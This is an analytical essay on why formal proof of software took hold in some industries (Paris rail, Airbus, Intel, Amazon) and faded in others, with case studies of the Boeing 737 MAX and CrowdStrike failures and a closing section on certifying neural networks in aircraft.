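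Finding an error in a proof can be slow. It took eleven years for someone to find the flaw in an 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. An American and a Japanese group once announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered its result only after a third group's proof supported the American one.

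De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs would never get this attention, because they are long, dull and useful for only one program. They also argued that real specifications are enormous and change constantly. The French railways' payroll, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates, including different ones for travelling uphill and downhill. Changing one line can break a program, so they saw no reason why a proof should survive the change. They also saw no reason why proofs of small algorithms should add up to a proof of a large system.

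De Millo and colleagues also worried about overconfidence, and they compared the design of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, to the Titanic. Euclid's designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because verified programs should not have any.

An earlier version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, presented at a conference in 1977, was more hopeful. It suggested that programmers could build and reuse general components, which would give more people a reason to examine each one. It also described a fast text-searching algorithm that a researcher had proved correct and installed in Berkeley's text editor. A systems programmer who did not understand the algorithm replaced it with a much slower one.

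### The replies, and what later proofs showed

Practitioners such as Pomerantz and Glazer (1979), in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, were delighted. Pomerantz, who managed business computing, was glad to learn why he did not need to look for proofs of his company's programs. Richard Hill of the market research firm A.C. Nielsen, whose letter appeared with Pomerantz and Glazer's, could not recall one occasion in ten years when a proof would have helped. He cited a survey of 69 organisations whose computing staff spent 48% of their time on maintenance and enhancement. Only 17% of that time, or about 8% of the total, went to debugging and emergency fixes. Hill thought mistaken specifications were a much more expensive problem.

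In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Leslie Lamport, who later created TLA+, pointed out that the journal's rules for publishing programs covered indentation and comments but did not require authors to show that a program was correct. Lamport wanted programmers to convince readers as mathematicians do, which requires rigorous argument but not formal proof. In a later comment on the letter, Lamport credited De Millo and colleagues with excellent observations but said they had compared a sensible engineering approach without verification to an unrealistic view of verification that only naive enthusiasts held. Lamport conceded that there were quite a few such enthusiasts.

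The most detailed reply came from W. D. Maurer, who taught verification at George Washington University. De Millo and colleagues had joked that anyone who ran into the hall to announce a verification would become a social pariah. Maurer had done something similar. A colleague was struggling to prove that a short sorting program always finishes. The program compares neighbouring numbers in a list of 100. If the two are in order, it moves one place forward. If not, it swaps them and moves one place back, or forward if it is already at the start. Because the program can move back, its position alone does not show progress towards finishing.

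Maurer had left and was a mile down the interstate when the answer came. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, and I the program's current position. The proof uses the quantity

2U − I + 99.

A move forward without a swap raises I by 1, so the quantity falls by 1. A swap followed by a move back lowers both U and I by 1, which lowers the quantity by 2 and raises it by 1, so it falls by 1 overall. A swap at the start, followed by a move forward, lowers it by 3. So the quantity, which is a whole number, falls after every comparison. It cannot be negative when the program makes a comparison, because I is then at most 99, so the program must eventually stop. Maurer rushed back to tell the colleague.

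De Millo and colleagues answered that Maurer had enjoyed the problem because the program was interesting and only 11 lines long. They doubted that he would think as hard about a report generator in someone's accounting software. They also said there was no objective evidence that verification worked even as well as unsystematic testing. Some evidence came later from SHOLIS, where proofs exposed 50 faults in a specification that two teams had already reviewed.

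They predicted that no verifier would ever approve a large, complex program. Line 14, seL4 and the CompCert compiler have since proved them wrong, and *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) lists several other examples, including a project to verify an internet router. Dassault's savings on each new release suggest that they were also too pessimistic about changes to programs.

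They were right that hardly anyone would read the proofs, but machines can check them, so people can examine the specification and the proof checker instead. Many projects can share one checker, which gives its users good reason to look for faults in it. A widely used component such as seL4 also attracts more scrutiny than a program written for one customer, much as they had hoped in the 1977 version. The specification still needs human critics, as the gap in Alstom's proofs for its trackside controller showed.

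### Who paid for the tools

Researchers who did proofs by machine depended on software that someone had to maintain. In Britain, much of the public money went to research that was still some way from a product. The Alvey programme ran from 1983 to 1987 with a budget of £350 million at 1982 prices. According to Jones and Thomas, it supported 210 projects, which lasted three years on average, and 2,500 people at its peak. Formal methods were one part of software engineering, which was one of the programme's four areas, so the £350 million total does not show how much they received.

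Alvey's largest software engineering project brought together Manchester University and the computer maker ICL. Researchers at Manchester and the Rutherford laboratory produced a proof assistant called Mural, which they licensed to the Winfrith Atomic Energy Establishment. Alvey paid for "pre-competitive" research, which firms can share before they develop rival products. That is a reasonable use of public money, but it can leave a promising tool with no one to maintain it when the grant ends.

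The European Union funded some of the later steps. Its Rodin project, led by Newcastle University, built tools for Event-B, and a second project, Deploy, worked with companies including SAP and Bosch to put the tools into use. Jean-Raymond Abrial, the French inventor of B, did the central work on the tools with colleagues in Zurich, so the result is hard to credit to any one country.

French public laboratories had industrial users early on, notably Airbus, which used Caveat, Frama-C and Astrée. A permanent laboratory such as the CEA can respond to a user's complaints more easily than a doctoral student whose funding lasts three years. Companies also took over selling and maintaining Atelier B and Astrée. These tools are the successes, and French laboratories presumably also built others that no company wanted.

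Much of the early American funding came from defence and went towards computer security. The government paid for proof tools that suited its A1 evaluators, but its export controls and its insistence on the Multics computer made the tools harder for anyone else to adopt. Defence money also supported critics of program proof, since the US Army Research Office helped to fund De Millo and colleagues.

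Other American researchers did work closely with industry, as with ACL2 at AMD and SLAM at Microsoft. In both France and America, the tools that lasted had a user with a pressing problem and an organisation willing to maintain them. The French public sector may have been better at bringing such users and organisations together, but a handful of cases is too few to establish that.

### IBM's CICS project with Oxford

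A collaboration between IBM, a large industrial user, and Oxford University, a leading university, had little lasting effect despite 12 years of contract work. IBM's Customer Information Control System (CICS) handled transactions for major banks and retailers, and by 1988 it had well over half a million lines of code. In 1981 IBM's laboratory at Hursley, in southern England, signed a contract with Oxford to specify parts of CICS formally. Researchers at Oxford were then developing the Z notation, and the problems they met in describing CICS influenced the notation's design.

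IBM and Oxford researchers compared the problems found at each stage of development with those found under the older method. The new method exposed more problems early and left fewer overall. IBM and Oxford shared a Queen's Award for Technological Achievement in 1992, and the contract ended the next year. When several of the original participants met again in September 2011, they found little trace of Z at Hursley.

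Jones and Thomas attribute this mainly to people. IBM probably had not quite enough supporters, some of them moved to other jobs, and less sympathetic managers took over decisions about methods. One fairly senior manager, told that Z was just mathematical notation, replied, "I hate mathematics". Engineers also wanted better tools and a recognised standard for Z, which did not arrive until 2002. Cliff Jones was a consultant on the project, so this is an insider's account, but it is frank about the problems of a project that won an award.

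IBM's laboratory at Böblingen, in Germany, sent most of its active programmers on a course in VDM, an older specification method. They attended in project groups, and after two weeks of lectures and exercises, each group spent a week starting a formal description of a simplified version of its own product. Hursley let individuals sign up for the same course more or less at random, so it had no team that already knew the method when the CICS work began. Both laboratories belonged to the same American company, and the difference in training came from their managers' choices rather than from a difference between German and British engineers.

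CICS also had no customer that insisted on formal methods, as RATP did. Jones and Thomas describe no bank or regulator that required Z, so a new manager could drop it without losing sales.

### What the surveys can establish

Three groups of researchers asked people who work with formal methods about obstacles like these. For *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) advertised a questionnaire mainly through European and North American channels. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) questioned prominent specialists for *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*. Brugger and colleagues interviewed people who had used deductive verification, which means proving that code meets its specification.

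| Survey | Participants | Recruitment | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleirscher and Marmsoler | 216, from August 2017 to March 2019 | Online groups, mailing lists and personal contacts | 72% had used formal methods in academia and 50% in practice |
| Garavel and colleagues | 130 of 170 invited experts, in June 2020 | Chosen by the organisers | No questions about background |
| Brugger and colleagues | 30 interviews, 29 of them analysed | Professional contacts and referrals | 21 from academia or the public sector; 17 had helped develop tools they used |

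In Garavel and colleagues' survey, 66.9% of the formal methods experts agreed that most academic researchers put too little effort into usable, robust tools, and 60.8% agreed that these researchers were too driven by novelty. In 67 comments, experts attributed these problems to a lack of credit or money for work on usable tools. They disagreed about the remedy, with 38.5% saying that academics should develop usable tools themselves and 36.2% saying that academics should build only prototypes and leave the rest to industry. Some research groups do maintain a tool for decades, and the experts' examples included the Scandinavian model checker UPPAAL and Microsoft's solver Z3.

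When asked what limited industrial use, the experts most often chose engineers' lack of training (71.5%). Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents ranked skills and education second, behind the difficulty of applying the methods to large systems. Education had also come first in the survey of American aerospace, so the complaint is common well beyond the United States. However, the answers may partly reflect specialists' tendency to think that other people should learn more about their subject.

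The surveys seem to disagree about how hard it is to keep proofs up to date. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents rated this the least difficult of the obstacles listed, while Brugger and colleagues identified it as a major barrier. This is probably because the first group included many users of model checking, which is highly automatic. Theorem prover users were among the most likely to call maintenance a tough problem. De Millo and colleagues' warning about changing programs therefore still applies to some extent to the most demanding kind of proof.

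The interviews also help explain why good tools may not be enough. Brugger and colleagues analysed interviews with 29 people, of whom 22 said that verification is most useful when the software is critical, and 11 said that it needs well-defined requirements. Ten raised its cost when discussing why people don't adopt it. Several of these people build verification tools, so their doubts about the cost deserve some weight.

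Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that personal interest was the strongest motive for using formal methods and that regulators were only a minor one. This is weak evidence against the idea that regulation drives their use, because most respondents had used the methods in academia, where no regulator requires them. The survey may also have missed signalling engineers who use the B method because a contract demands it but don't join online groups about formal methods.

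None of the surveys can support a claim about nations. Garavel and colleagues chose not to collect personal details, although a few experts remarked that formal methods had been more successful in Europe than in the United States or China. Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that their advertisements could have reached up to 20,000 people, so perhaps only about 1% replied, and those who did were probably unusually interested. Brugger and colleagues interviewed 19 people from European institutions and ten from American ones, groups so small that one answer could change the comparison. If nine of the Europeans and six of the Americans had complained about tools, the rates would be 47% and 60%, but with one fewer complaint the American rate would be 50%. The study also classified people by the location of their institution's headquarters, so someone working in London for an American company would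 count as American.

### Training for different jobs

The surveys offer better clues about professions. Three experts in Garavel and colleagues' survey saw virtually no gap between research and practice in hardware companies, and another described equivalence checking as standard there. A hardware engineer can start an equivalence check with two existing versions of a circuit, while a programmer who wants a proof often must first write down, in an unfamiliar notation, what the program should do.

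Programmers can learn to read such a notation quite quickly. Praxis gave its engineers one day of discrete mathematics and four days of VDM or Z. This was enough for computer science graduates to begin to understand a specification, but they needed much of a project, with experienced colleagues nearby, to learn to write a good one. The telecommunications company STC trained more than 200 engineers in VDM and mathematics over two or three years. After STC's management changed, two of the people behind this work left for Praxis.

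Managers' support mattered in the United States too. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills persuaded the director of IBM's Federal Systems Division to attend the first course on Mills's formal approach. After that, managers below the director could not claim to be too busy to attend, and most of the division's development engineers eventually took the course.

Universities have been less consistent. De Millo and colleagues likened teaching verification to beginners to teaching open-heart surgery in introductory biology, and even Maurer taught verification only in more advanced courses. In a 2020 survey by Garavel and colleagues, 79% of experts wanted formal methods in bachelor's degrees. Half said universities gave the subject too little attention, and another 31.5% said universities gave it enough attention but scattered it across the curriculum.

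Safety engineers need a different skill from either group, which is the ability to read formal specifications critically, even if they never write one. Their work starts with the ways a system could hurt someone, so they need to judge whether a specification covers those hazards and whether its assumptions are realistic. IBM had to add special courses for people who only needed to read Z, and Praxis rewrote its specifications in clear English for clients. RATP employed engineers who could judge formal specifications themselves.

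## What best explains the differences between the cases

RATP had staff who could judge the proofs it asked for, but Airbus and Intel used proof for many years without a customer like RATP. A good explanation has to cover all three, as well as the places where the use of proof declined.

| | Paris rail | British defence and nuclear | Airbus | Intel | US secure computers | Amazon and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
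| Who demanded proof | RATP, the customer | Ministry of Defence; nuclear regulator | Nobody; Airbus proposed it | Nobody outside Intel | Department of Defense | Nobody outside the firms |
| Who paid | RATP and its suppliers | Mostly the state | Airbus, helped by public laboratories | Intel | Manufacturers and defence research funds | The firms |
| Cost of a late fault | Possible deaths | Possible deaths | Possible deaths | $475 million in 1994 | Leaked secrets, hard to price | Usually small, but large for lost data |
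| How often the product changed | Rarely | Rarely | Occasional releases | New designs often, but each chip fixed once made | Slowly, while rival products changed fast | Often, in places daily |
| How automatic the tools were | By hand at first, later over 90% of proof obligations | About 75% of SHOLIS's code obligations | High by 2020 | Very high for comparing circuits, lower for arithmetic | Low | High, for limited checks |
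| Which incident mattered | None; unsafe behaviour in SACEM's trials | None clear | None clear | Pentium division bug | Successful trial attacks | None at Amazon; driver crashes at Microsoft |
| Whether the practice lasted | Yes, though some suppliers avoided B | Requirement ended in 2005; SPARK continued | Yes | Yes | Only in a few products | Yes at Amazon; Microsoft withdrew its driver verifier |

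No single row separates the cases where proof lasted from the others. The row on tools comes closest, but good tools were partly a result of success. RATP wanted more proofs, so it paid for Atelier B, which made later proofs cheaper. In 1993, a survey by Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, quoted by Woodcock and colleagues, found that tools had been "neither necessary nor sufficient" for successful projects, although industry would need them to adopt the methods fully. SACEM fits this finding, since its proofs were done by hand.

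### Regulators and customers

RATP and Britain's Ministry of Defence (MoD) make a good test of regulatory pull because both were public customers that required proof in the 1990s for software whose failure could kill people. RATP's engineers kept using proof even after procurement law stopped them from requiring B, while the MoD dropped its requirement in 2005.

RATP bought similar train systems repeatedly from a few suppliers, so a firm that learned B could use it again on the next line. The MoD bought many kinds of equipment from many firms, some of which might have needed proof for only one contract. RATP also checked its suppliers' work more closely than the MoD checked SHOLIS, and suppliers have little reason to get better at producing evidence that their customer does not read.

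The nuclear regulator could have refused to license Sizewell B, and it got the proofs it wanted. But Britain did not build another reactor like it in the following decades, so the team had no similar project where it could reuse its work.

The centre that rated computers under the Orange Book could not promise suppliers any sales. MacKenzie and Pottinger found that formal verification of designs was no more common in the mid-1990s than in the mid-1980s and, contrary to expectations, had not extended to code. They also note that defence cuts after the Cold War led buyers to look for cheaper commercial products. Even a better standard might have struggled in that market.

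A recommendation in a standard has less force than a requirement. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to replace the signalling on four London Underground lines. Transport for London gave Bombardier a £354 million contract in 2011, then ended it after problems that included faulty logic for deciding when trains could move. The replacement contract, with Thales, was worth about £760 million. The European railway standard highly recommends formal methods for such work, and Bernardi and colleagues argue that formal models would have exposed the inconsistencies early. They do not say which methods Bombardier used, so the case is only suggestive. But it fits the view that RATP achieved more than the standard did.

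Regulation cannot fully explain the differences, since nobody required proof from Intel or Amazon. But a regulator can encourage proof without requiring it, by accepting it in place of expensive tests, as Airbus's experience shows.

### Nationality

Intel and AMD proved their processors' arithmetic correct, while most American software companies relied on tests. A general American belief that proof has little value would not explain this difference, because American chip designers should have shared that belief. The two industries also recruit from the same universities, and one of SLAM's two creators at Microsoft had worked on hardware verification.

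The differences between circuits and programs, especially the cost of correcting a finished chip, explain this contrast better. That cost explains less well why Intel extended its proofs after 1995, when its processors could already accept some patches, but by then Intel had specialists and tools that made each further proof cheaper.

Formal methods also suit the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips. ASML's Ivo ter Horst told ter Beek and colleagues that the company uses model checking on the specified behaviour of its machines and then generates code from the same models. He explained that the software must give the hardware unambiguous instructions in every situation. This commercial reason would apply equally to a company in California.

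Nationality seems to explain more in avionics, where Airbus replaced unit tests with proofs and Rockwell Collins mostly did not. But the two firms also had different places in the supply chain. Comparing Airbus with Boeing would be fairer, but Boeing has published much less about its methods.

Dassault is also French, but by 2013 it had not replaced tests with proofs either. Two French firms could therefore differ about as much as a French firm and an American one.

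### Incidents

Bernardi and colleagues argue for formal verification by listing 16 serious failures in which software played a part, from a radiation machine that killed six patients to the accounting system behind Britain's Post Office scandal. But such failures have seldom led to wide use of formal verification, so something besides the size of its loss must have led Intel to adopt it.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

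Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. A flight-control function called MCAS was designed to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false high reading.

According to the FAA (2020), MCAS then lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The pilots moved the stabiliser back with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which lowered the nose again five seconds later.

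Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each MCAS command moves the stabiliser 2 units in the wrong direction and the pilots reverse 1.5 of them, leaving it half a unit further off each time. If the pilots' other controls can compensate for at most 4 units, they reach their limit after eight commands.

The software followed its requirements at every step, so a proof that the code met them would have succeeded. A model checker could have found the dangerous sequence if engineers had modelled a sensor that could give false readings and checked that one faulty sensor could never leave the pilots unable to raise the nose. *Correctness by Construction*, a post on a system safety mailing list, says Boeing does not appear to have simulated such a failure. Engineers who did not think of it for a simulator might have left it out of a formal model too. A conservative model would have helped, because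 it lets the sensor give any reading unless someone justifies a narrower range.

The investigators mostly recommended measures other than formal proof. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, makes 12 main recommendations, none of which is for formal proof. They include assessing how changes affect the whole aircraft, employing more human factors specialists and checking that the FAA has enough experienced engineers to oversee Boeing.

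The reviewers found that Boeing had first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then adapted it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive without consistently updating its safety analyses. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, but this did not happen on the accident flights. The US National Transportation Safety Board made seven recommendations, mainly about how pilots recognise and respond to failures when several alarms sound at once.

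Boeing's main corrections were changes to the requirements. The new MCAS compares two sensors, gives only one command each time the angle of attack becomes too large, and stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft. Engineers could check all three properties formally. The FAA instead planned to assess the software under the existing standard, DO-178B, as part of a wider review that had already taken more than 60,000 hours.

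A smaller fault was closer to the kind that proof catches. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the display software gave the warning only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge. A proof would have exposed this if the specification had stated Boeing's intention.

Bernardi and colleagues think formal methods could have helped Boeing specify and check backup sensors, failures and the information given to pilots, if its safety culture had been stronger. This seems right, because the benefit would have come mainly from better requirements, and only engineers with the time and authority to question the design could have written them.

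#### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its software includes a driver that runs in the Windows kernel and checks the computer's activity against rules in frequently updated files.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule with 21 fields. The driver's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Every earlier rule of this type, and all 12 automated test cases, had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so the driver never needed the missing value. One of the new rules required a real comparison in that field, and the driver read past the end of its list.

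Formal tools are well suited to this kind of error. Reading item k from a list of n items is safe only if k is no larger than n. For the new type of rule, a tool would have had to prove that 21 is no larger than 20. CrowdStrike could have learned of the error from the failed proof in February, when it released the code, five months before the outage. The driver was written in C++, which is harder to analyse than SPARK, but Astrée had been proving Airbus's C code free of similar errors since 2003.

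Such a proof would have been useful even with frequent updates. CIRCL's *Learning from the Recent Windows/Falcon Sensor Outage*, from a computer security centre in Luxembourg, attributes the outage to the driver rather than the file it read. If CrowdStrike had proved that the driver could safely read any file, the result would have covered every later update file until someone changed the driver. Microsoft's certification tests did not cover later files, because they used only the update files that existed when CrowdStrike submitted each release.

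CrowdStrike did not propose formal proof in response to any of its six findings. It added one check that the driver stays within its list and another, run when the software is built, that each type of rule has the right number of values. It also began testing every field with a specific value instead of a wildcard, and releasing updates to a few computers first. Two outside companies were to review the driver's code.

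These were sensible choices. Adding the missing check takes much less work than proving a whole driver safe, and a gradual release can also catch problems that the proof would miss, such as a rule that mistakes harmless programs for attacks. But gradual release can miss problems too. Bernardi and colleagues describe a 2025 Google Cloud outage in which new code had been released region by region without trouble, because the faulty part ran only after a later policy change.

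Other engineers argued for safer technology. *CrowdStrike and Rust* (2024) argues that writing the driver in Rust would have made the outage less likely but would not have removed its root cause. In *No More Blue Fridays*, Gregg (2024) predicts that companies will avoid such crashes by moving kernel updates to eBPF, a system in which the kernel checks that a small program is safe before running it. That check is a form of automatic static analysis. Woodcock and colleagues report that the computer scientist John Rushby suggested formal methods might "disappear" into ordinary tools in this way, so that engineers benefit without having to learn them.

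#### Why the Pentium bug had a different effect

Boeing estimated in 2020 that the 737 MAX crisis had cost it about $18.4 billion, roughly 39 times what the Pentium bug cost Intel. Boeing therefore had a much stronger financial reason to act than Intel, but proving that the code met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes. CrowdStrike's error was easy to define, and its absence would have been easy to prove, but checks that took less work were available. CrowdStrike's customers also bore much of the loss, which one estimate put at nearly $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

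Intel paid for its own mistake, already had people working on formal methods, and could not have found every such error by running more tests. Proof addressed the cause, and no cheaper method worked as well. An incident seems to lead to the use of proof only under conditions like these, which also explains why the number of deaths is a poor predictor of whether proof is adopted.

### What "national culture" adds

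National culture alone cannot explain the differences, because people and tools moved easily between countries. Jean-Raymond Abrial worked on formal methods in Oxford, France and Zurich, and Siemens, a German company, took the line 14 approach to New York. Rod Chapman worked on SPARK at Praxis in England, and ter Beek and colleagues' survey lists him as a member of Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group.

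Governments also borrowed from one another. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, France and Britain all set up organisations like the American computer security centre and wrote their own versions of the Orange Book. A photograph in their article shows formal methods specialists who had gone to the National Security Agency in about 1987 to hear Tony Hoare, then at Oxford.

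Leadership in formal verification also shifted over time. In the 1980s, American security projects were among its most important users. By 1997, MacKenzie and Pottinger thought the lead was passing to safety-critical systems, where Europe played a much larger part. Falling defence budgets and demand from European railways and aircraft makers probably explain this shift better than national attitudes to evidence, which are unlikely to have reversed in a decade.

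Some national differences remain, such as France's public laboratories and engineering schools. These institutions made proof cheaper, and another country could build similar ones. They do not show that French engineers had a different standard for sufficient evidence. If the engineers had held a different standard, the B method should have spread well beyond rail in France, but it did not.

The culture of particular organisations probably mattered more, and it helps to explain whether a practice outlasts the people who started it. Proof survived at RATP, while Z faded at IBM's Hursley laboratory once some of its supporters had moved on. Economics best explains the broader pattern, since proof lasted where it saved the organisation paying for it more than it cost. A powerful customer or a regulator could change that calculation. National culture adds little, although it may have influenced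 the initial decisions to fund the laboratories and schools.

### Limits of the comparison

These six cases are well known largely because someone tried proof, so they provide little evidence about industries that had good reasons to try it and did not. Toyota does not fit the economic explanation well. Recalling cars is expensive, yet Bernardi and colleagues report that Toyota had not formally verified its throttle-control software, which experts strongly criticised in a 2013 court case. The high cost of late faults is evidently not enough to make a company adopt proof.

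The evidence also comes mostly from people who took part in the projects. Woodcock and colleagues collected data on 54 industrial projects, in 48 cases from people who had worked on the project, and called their sample "highly biased". Ter Beek and colleagues chose their examples and testimonies from their own expertise and experience. People probably publish fewer papers about abandoned projects. The favourable figures also need care, since Woodcock and colleagues cite a 1996 study that found weaknesses in the numerical claims for earlier projects.

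Six cases are also too few to isolate a cause. The table lists six possible influences on whether proof lasted. Even if each could only be present or absent, there would be 64 combinations, and the cases cover at most six. The influences also affect one another, as when RATP's demand for proof led to funding for better tools. The ranking of explanations is therefore a judgement about which one fits the most cases.

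### Conditions under which proof lasted

No case met all of the following conditions, but proof lasted where several of them held together. Each suggests a question about AI systems.

- A customer or authority could reject the product and had staff who could judge the proof. Does any buyer or regulator of AI have both?
- Engineers could state the required property precisely, and it stayed the same when the product changed. Which properties of an AI system can anyone state this way, and do they still apply to the next model?
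- Proof replaced other work, such as tests. Would an authority or the developer's own managers accept fewer tests in return for a proof?
- The developer bore much of the cost of a late fault and could not easily undo the damage. Who pays when an AI system fails, and can an update repair the harm?
- Tools could repeat most of the proof after a change. Can they do so before the developer releases another version?
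- Cheaper checks missed faults that proof could find. Which serious AI failures could proof rule out that testing, monitoring or a gradual release would miss?

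## Neural networks in aircraft, the European and American routes to approval

Aviation already meets several of those conditions. Authorities can refuse to approve an aircraft, they employ people who can judge technical evidence, and since 2011 their software standard has let proofs replace some tests. Aircraft makers now want to use neural networks, for instance to help pilots see in poor visibility. A neural network is a program that combines its inputs using numbers called weights, sometimes millions of them. A computer, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them until the program gives good answers on a set of examples, a process called training.

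### Why the software rules fit badly

Under DO-178C, the avionics software standard, engineers are expected to trace code back to requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this fails for a trained network. No engineer set a particular weight to meet a particular requirement, so there is nothing to trace. The network's behaviour comes from its training data, and a gap in that data, such as a lack of wet runways, can have the same effect as a missing requirement.

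Coverage measures also stop being useful. In ordinary software, they reveal code that no test has run. In a network, every input passes through every part of the calculation, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. A very small network with two inputs, a and b, might consist of two lines:

h = max(0, 2a − b)
output = 3 − 2h

The first line calculates 2a − b and replaces any negative result with zero. One test, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, runs both lines and gives 1.4. If the output should always be positive, the code passes this test but would fail with a = 2 and b = 0, which gives −5.

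Engineers train networks on powerful computers and then convert them to run on much smaller ones in the aircraft. The conversion can slightly change the network's outputs, so what engineers have shown about the trained network may not hold for the installed one, just as a proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program.

### General objectives in Europe, single cases in America

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance, publishing a roadmap in 2020 and then a series of concept papers. These are built around learning assurance, EASA's name for evidence that a machine-learning process has produced an adequate model. A developer must define the conditions in which the network will operate (its operational design domain) and show that the data represent them. The developer must also test the network on separate data, estimate how well it will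 handle new inputs, and show that small disturbances do not cause large errors. Finally, the developer must show that the network performs no worse after it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer.

At first, EASA will accept only networks trained entirely before installation, on examples with known answers. It will not accept them at Levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

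The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a little later and learns from individual applications. It uses existing rules wherever it can and settles new questions in an "issue paper", which records what evidence it will accept from an applicant. It wants to start with low-risk functions and with networks that do not change in service. In Europe, EASA has also handled early applications individually.

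EASA's objectives set out what all applicants need to show, but Werner (2026) points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use. The FAA's approach produces evidence that was accepted in a real case, but the next applicant's system may be very different. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, want the regulators to publish more of what they expect in common cases. They warn that satisfying two regimes could make networks too expensive to certify.

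The regulators also differ over what the evidence should cover. The FAA worries that the standard the industry is drafting focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The agency has listed six characteristics that it expects developers to turn into requirements. The table applies them to an invented network that suggests altitudes to pilots, and includes a judgement about whether proof could help.

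| Characteristic | Question about the network | Could proof help? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its answers match the correct ones in the data? | No, engineers measure this |
| Behaviour | Can it ever suggest an altitude above the aircraft's limit? | Yes |
| Expected error | How wrong will it typically be on new flights? | No, this is a statistical estimate |
| Confidence | How much can engineers trust its answers, statistically? | No |
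| Sensitivity | How far can its answer move if the aircraft's weight changes by 1%? | Yes |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover every permitted weight and temperature? | Partly, since a program can search for gaps |

The FAA does not require proof for any of these. But a proof is about a finished product, so the FAA's approach could suit proof at least as well as EASA's.

### The cruise-level adviser

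Collins Aerospace deliberately gave the FAA an easy case. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitudes to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the function is rated Level D, meaning its failure would have only minor effects.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins submitted three kinds of evidence. It described the network's design and intended operating conditions. It explained where the training data came from, how engineers selected the data and how they trained the network. It also supplied test results showing that the network was accurate and reliable enough for its purpose. The FAA and Collins agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA approved an issue paper that covers several of its equipment standards.

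The published account mentions no formal proof, but Collins did not need one at Level D, where the problems with tracing and coverage hardly arose. Cofer (2023) had already suggested in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that developers could treat networks at this level as black boxes and test them against their requirements. Collins could also compare the network's answers with those of the older algorithm, which was probably a good way to check them, but a network that recognises runways has no such reference.

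The case is therefore a useful precedent for simple advisory functions, but it provides little evidence about networks that could cause an accident. Cofer, who works for Collins, also co-wrote the account of its success.

### How to prove something about a network

The small network above can show how formal verification works. Suppose a always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The aim is to prove that the output is positive for all values of a and b in these ranges.

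The smallest possible value of 2a − b comes from the smallest a and the largest b:

2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5.

The largest comes from the largest a and the smallest b:

2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.

Both are positive, so replacing negative values with zero changes nothing, and h lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The output, 3 − 2h, is smallest when h is largest, so it lies between 3 − 2.2 = 0.8 and 3 − 1 = 2.0 and is always positive. Unlike the test, which covered one input, this calculation covers infinitely many.

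Astrée uses this same interval method on ordinary code, and in both settings it can raise false alarms because it ignores relationships between values. A more exact tool tracks those relationships, but it must then handle the max step. If a could be as low as 0, then 2a − b could be negative or positive, and the tool might have to analyse the two cases separately. With 32 such steps, there could be up to 2^32 combinations, or about 4.3 billion. Good tools rule out most of them early, but the worst case doubles with every added step.

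Such tools can find errors as well as prove their absence. Cofer and colleagues used one, Marabou, to check a Boeing network designed to avoid collisions. Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another flying in the same direction dangerously close to it (within 2,750 metres). It also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance in the model.

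### Larger networks and camera images

Image networks are hard to analyse partly because of their size. One team built a network to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a runway, and made its task much simpler so that they could analyse it with Marabou. They reduced each camera image to 128 × 256 grey pixels and then to 8 × 16, which cut the input from 32,768 numbers to 128. Their network has only 32 hidden values, the intermediate results that h represents in the small example.

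Tools can handle much larger networks if the property is narrow enough. In 2022 VNN-COMP, a competition for these tools, included problems about an image classifier with 138 million weights. Tools had to determine whether small changes to the pixels of a particular photograph could change the network's answer. A proof that they cannot is useful, but it covers only images very close to that photograph.

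An airline needs to know whether the network will recognise every runway it may encounter, but nobody can write that requirement as a mathematical condition on pixels. Most combinations of pixel values look like random noise, and the same runway produces very different pixels at dawn and in rain. A faster verification tool would not solve this problem, because it would still have no specification to check the network against.

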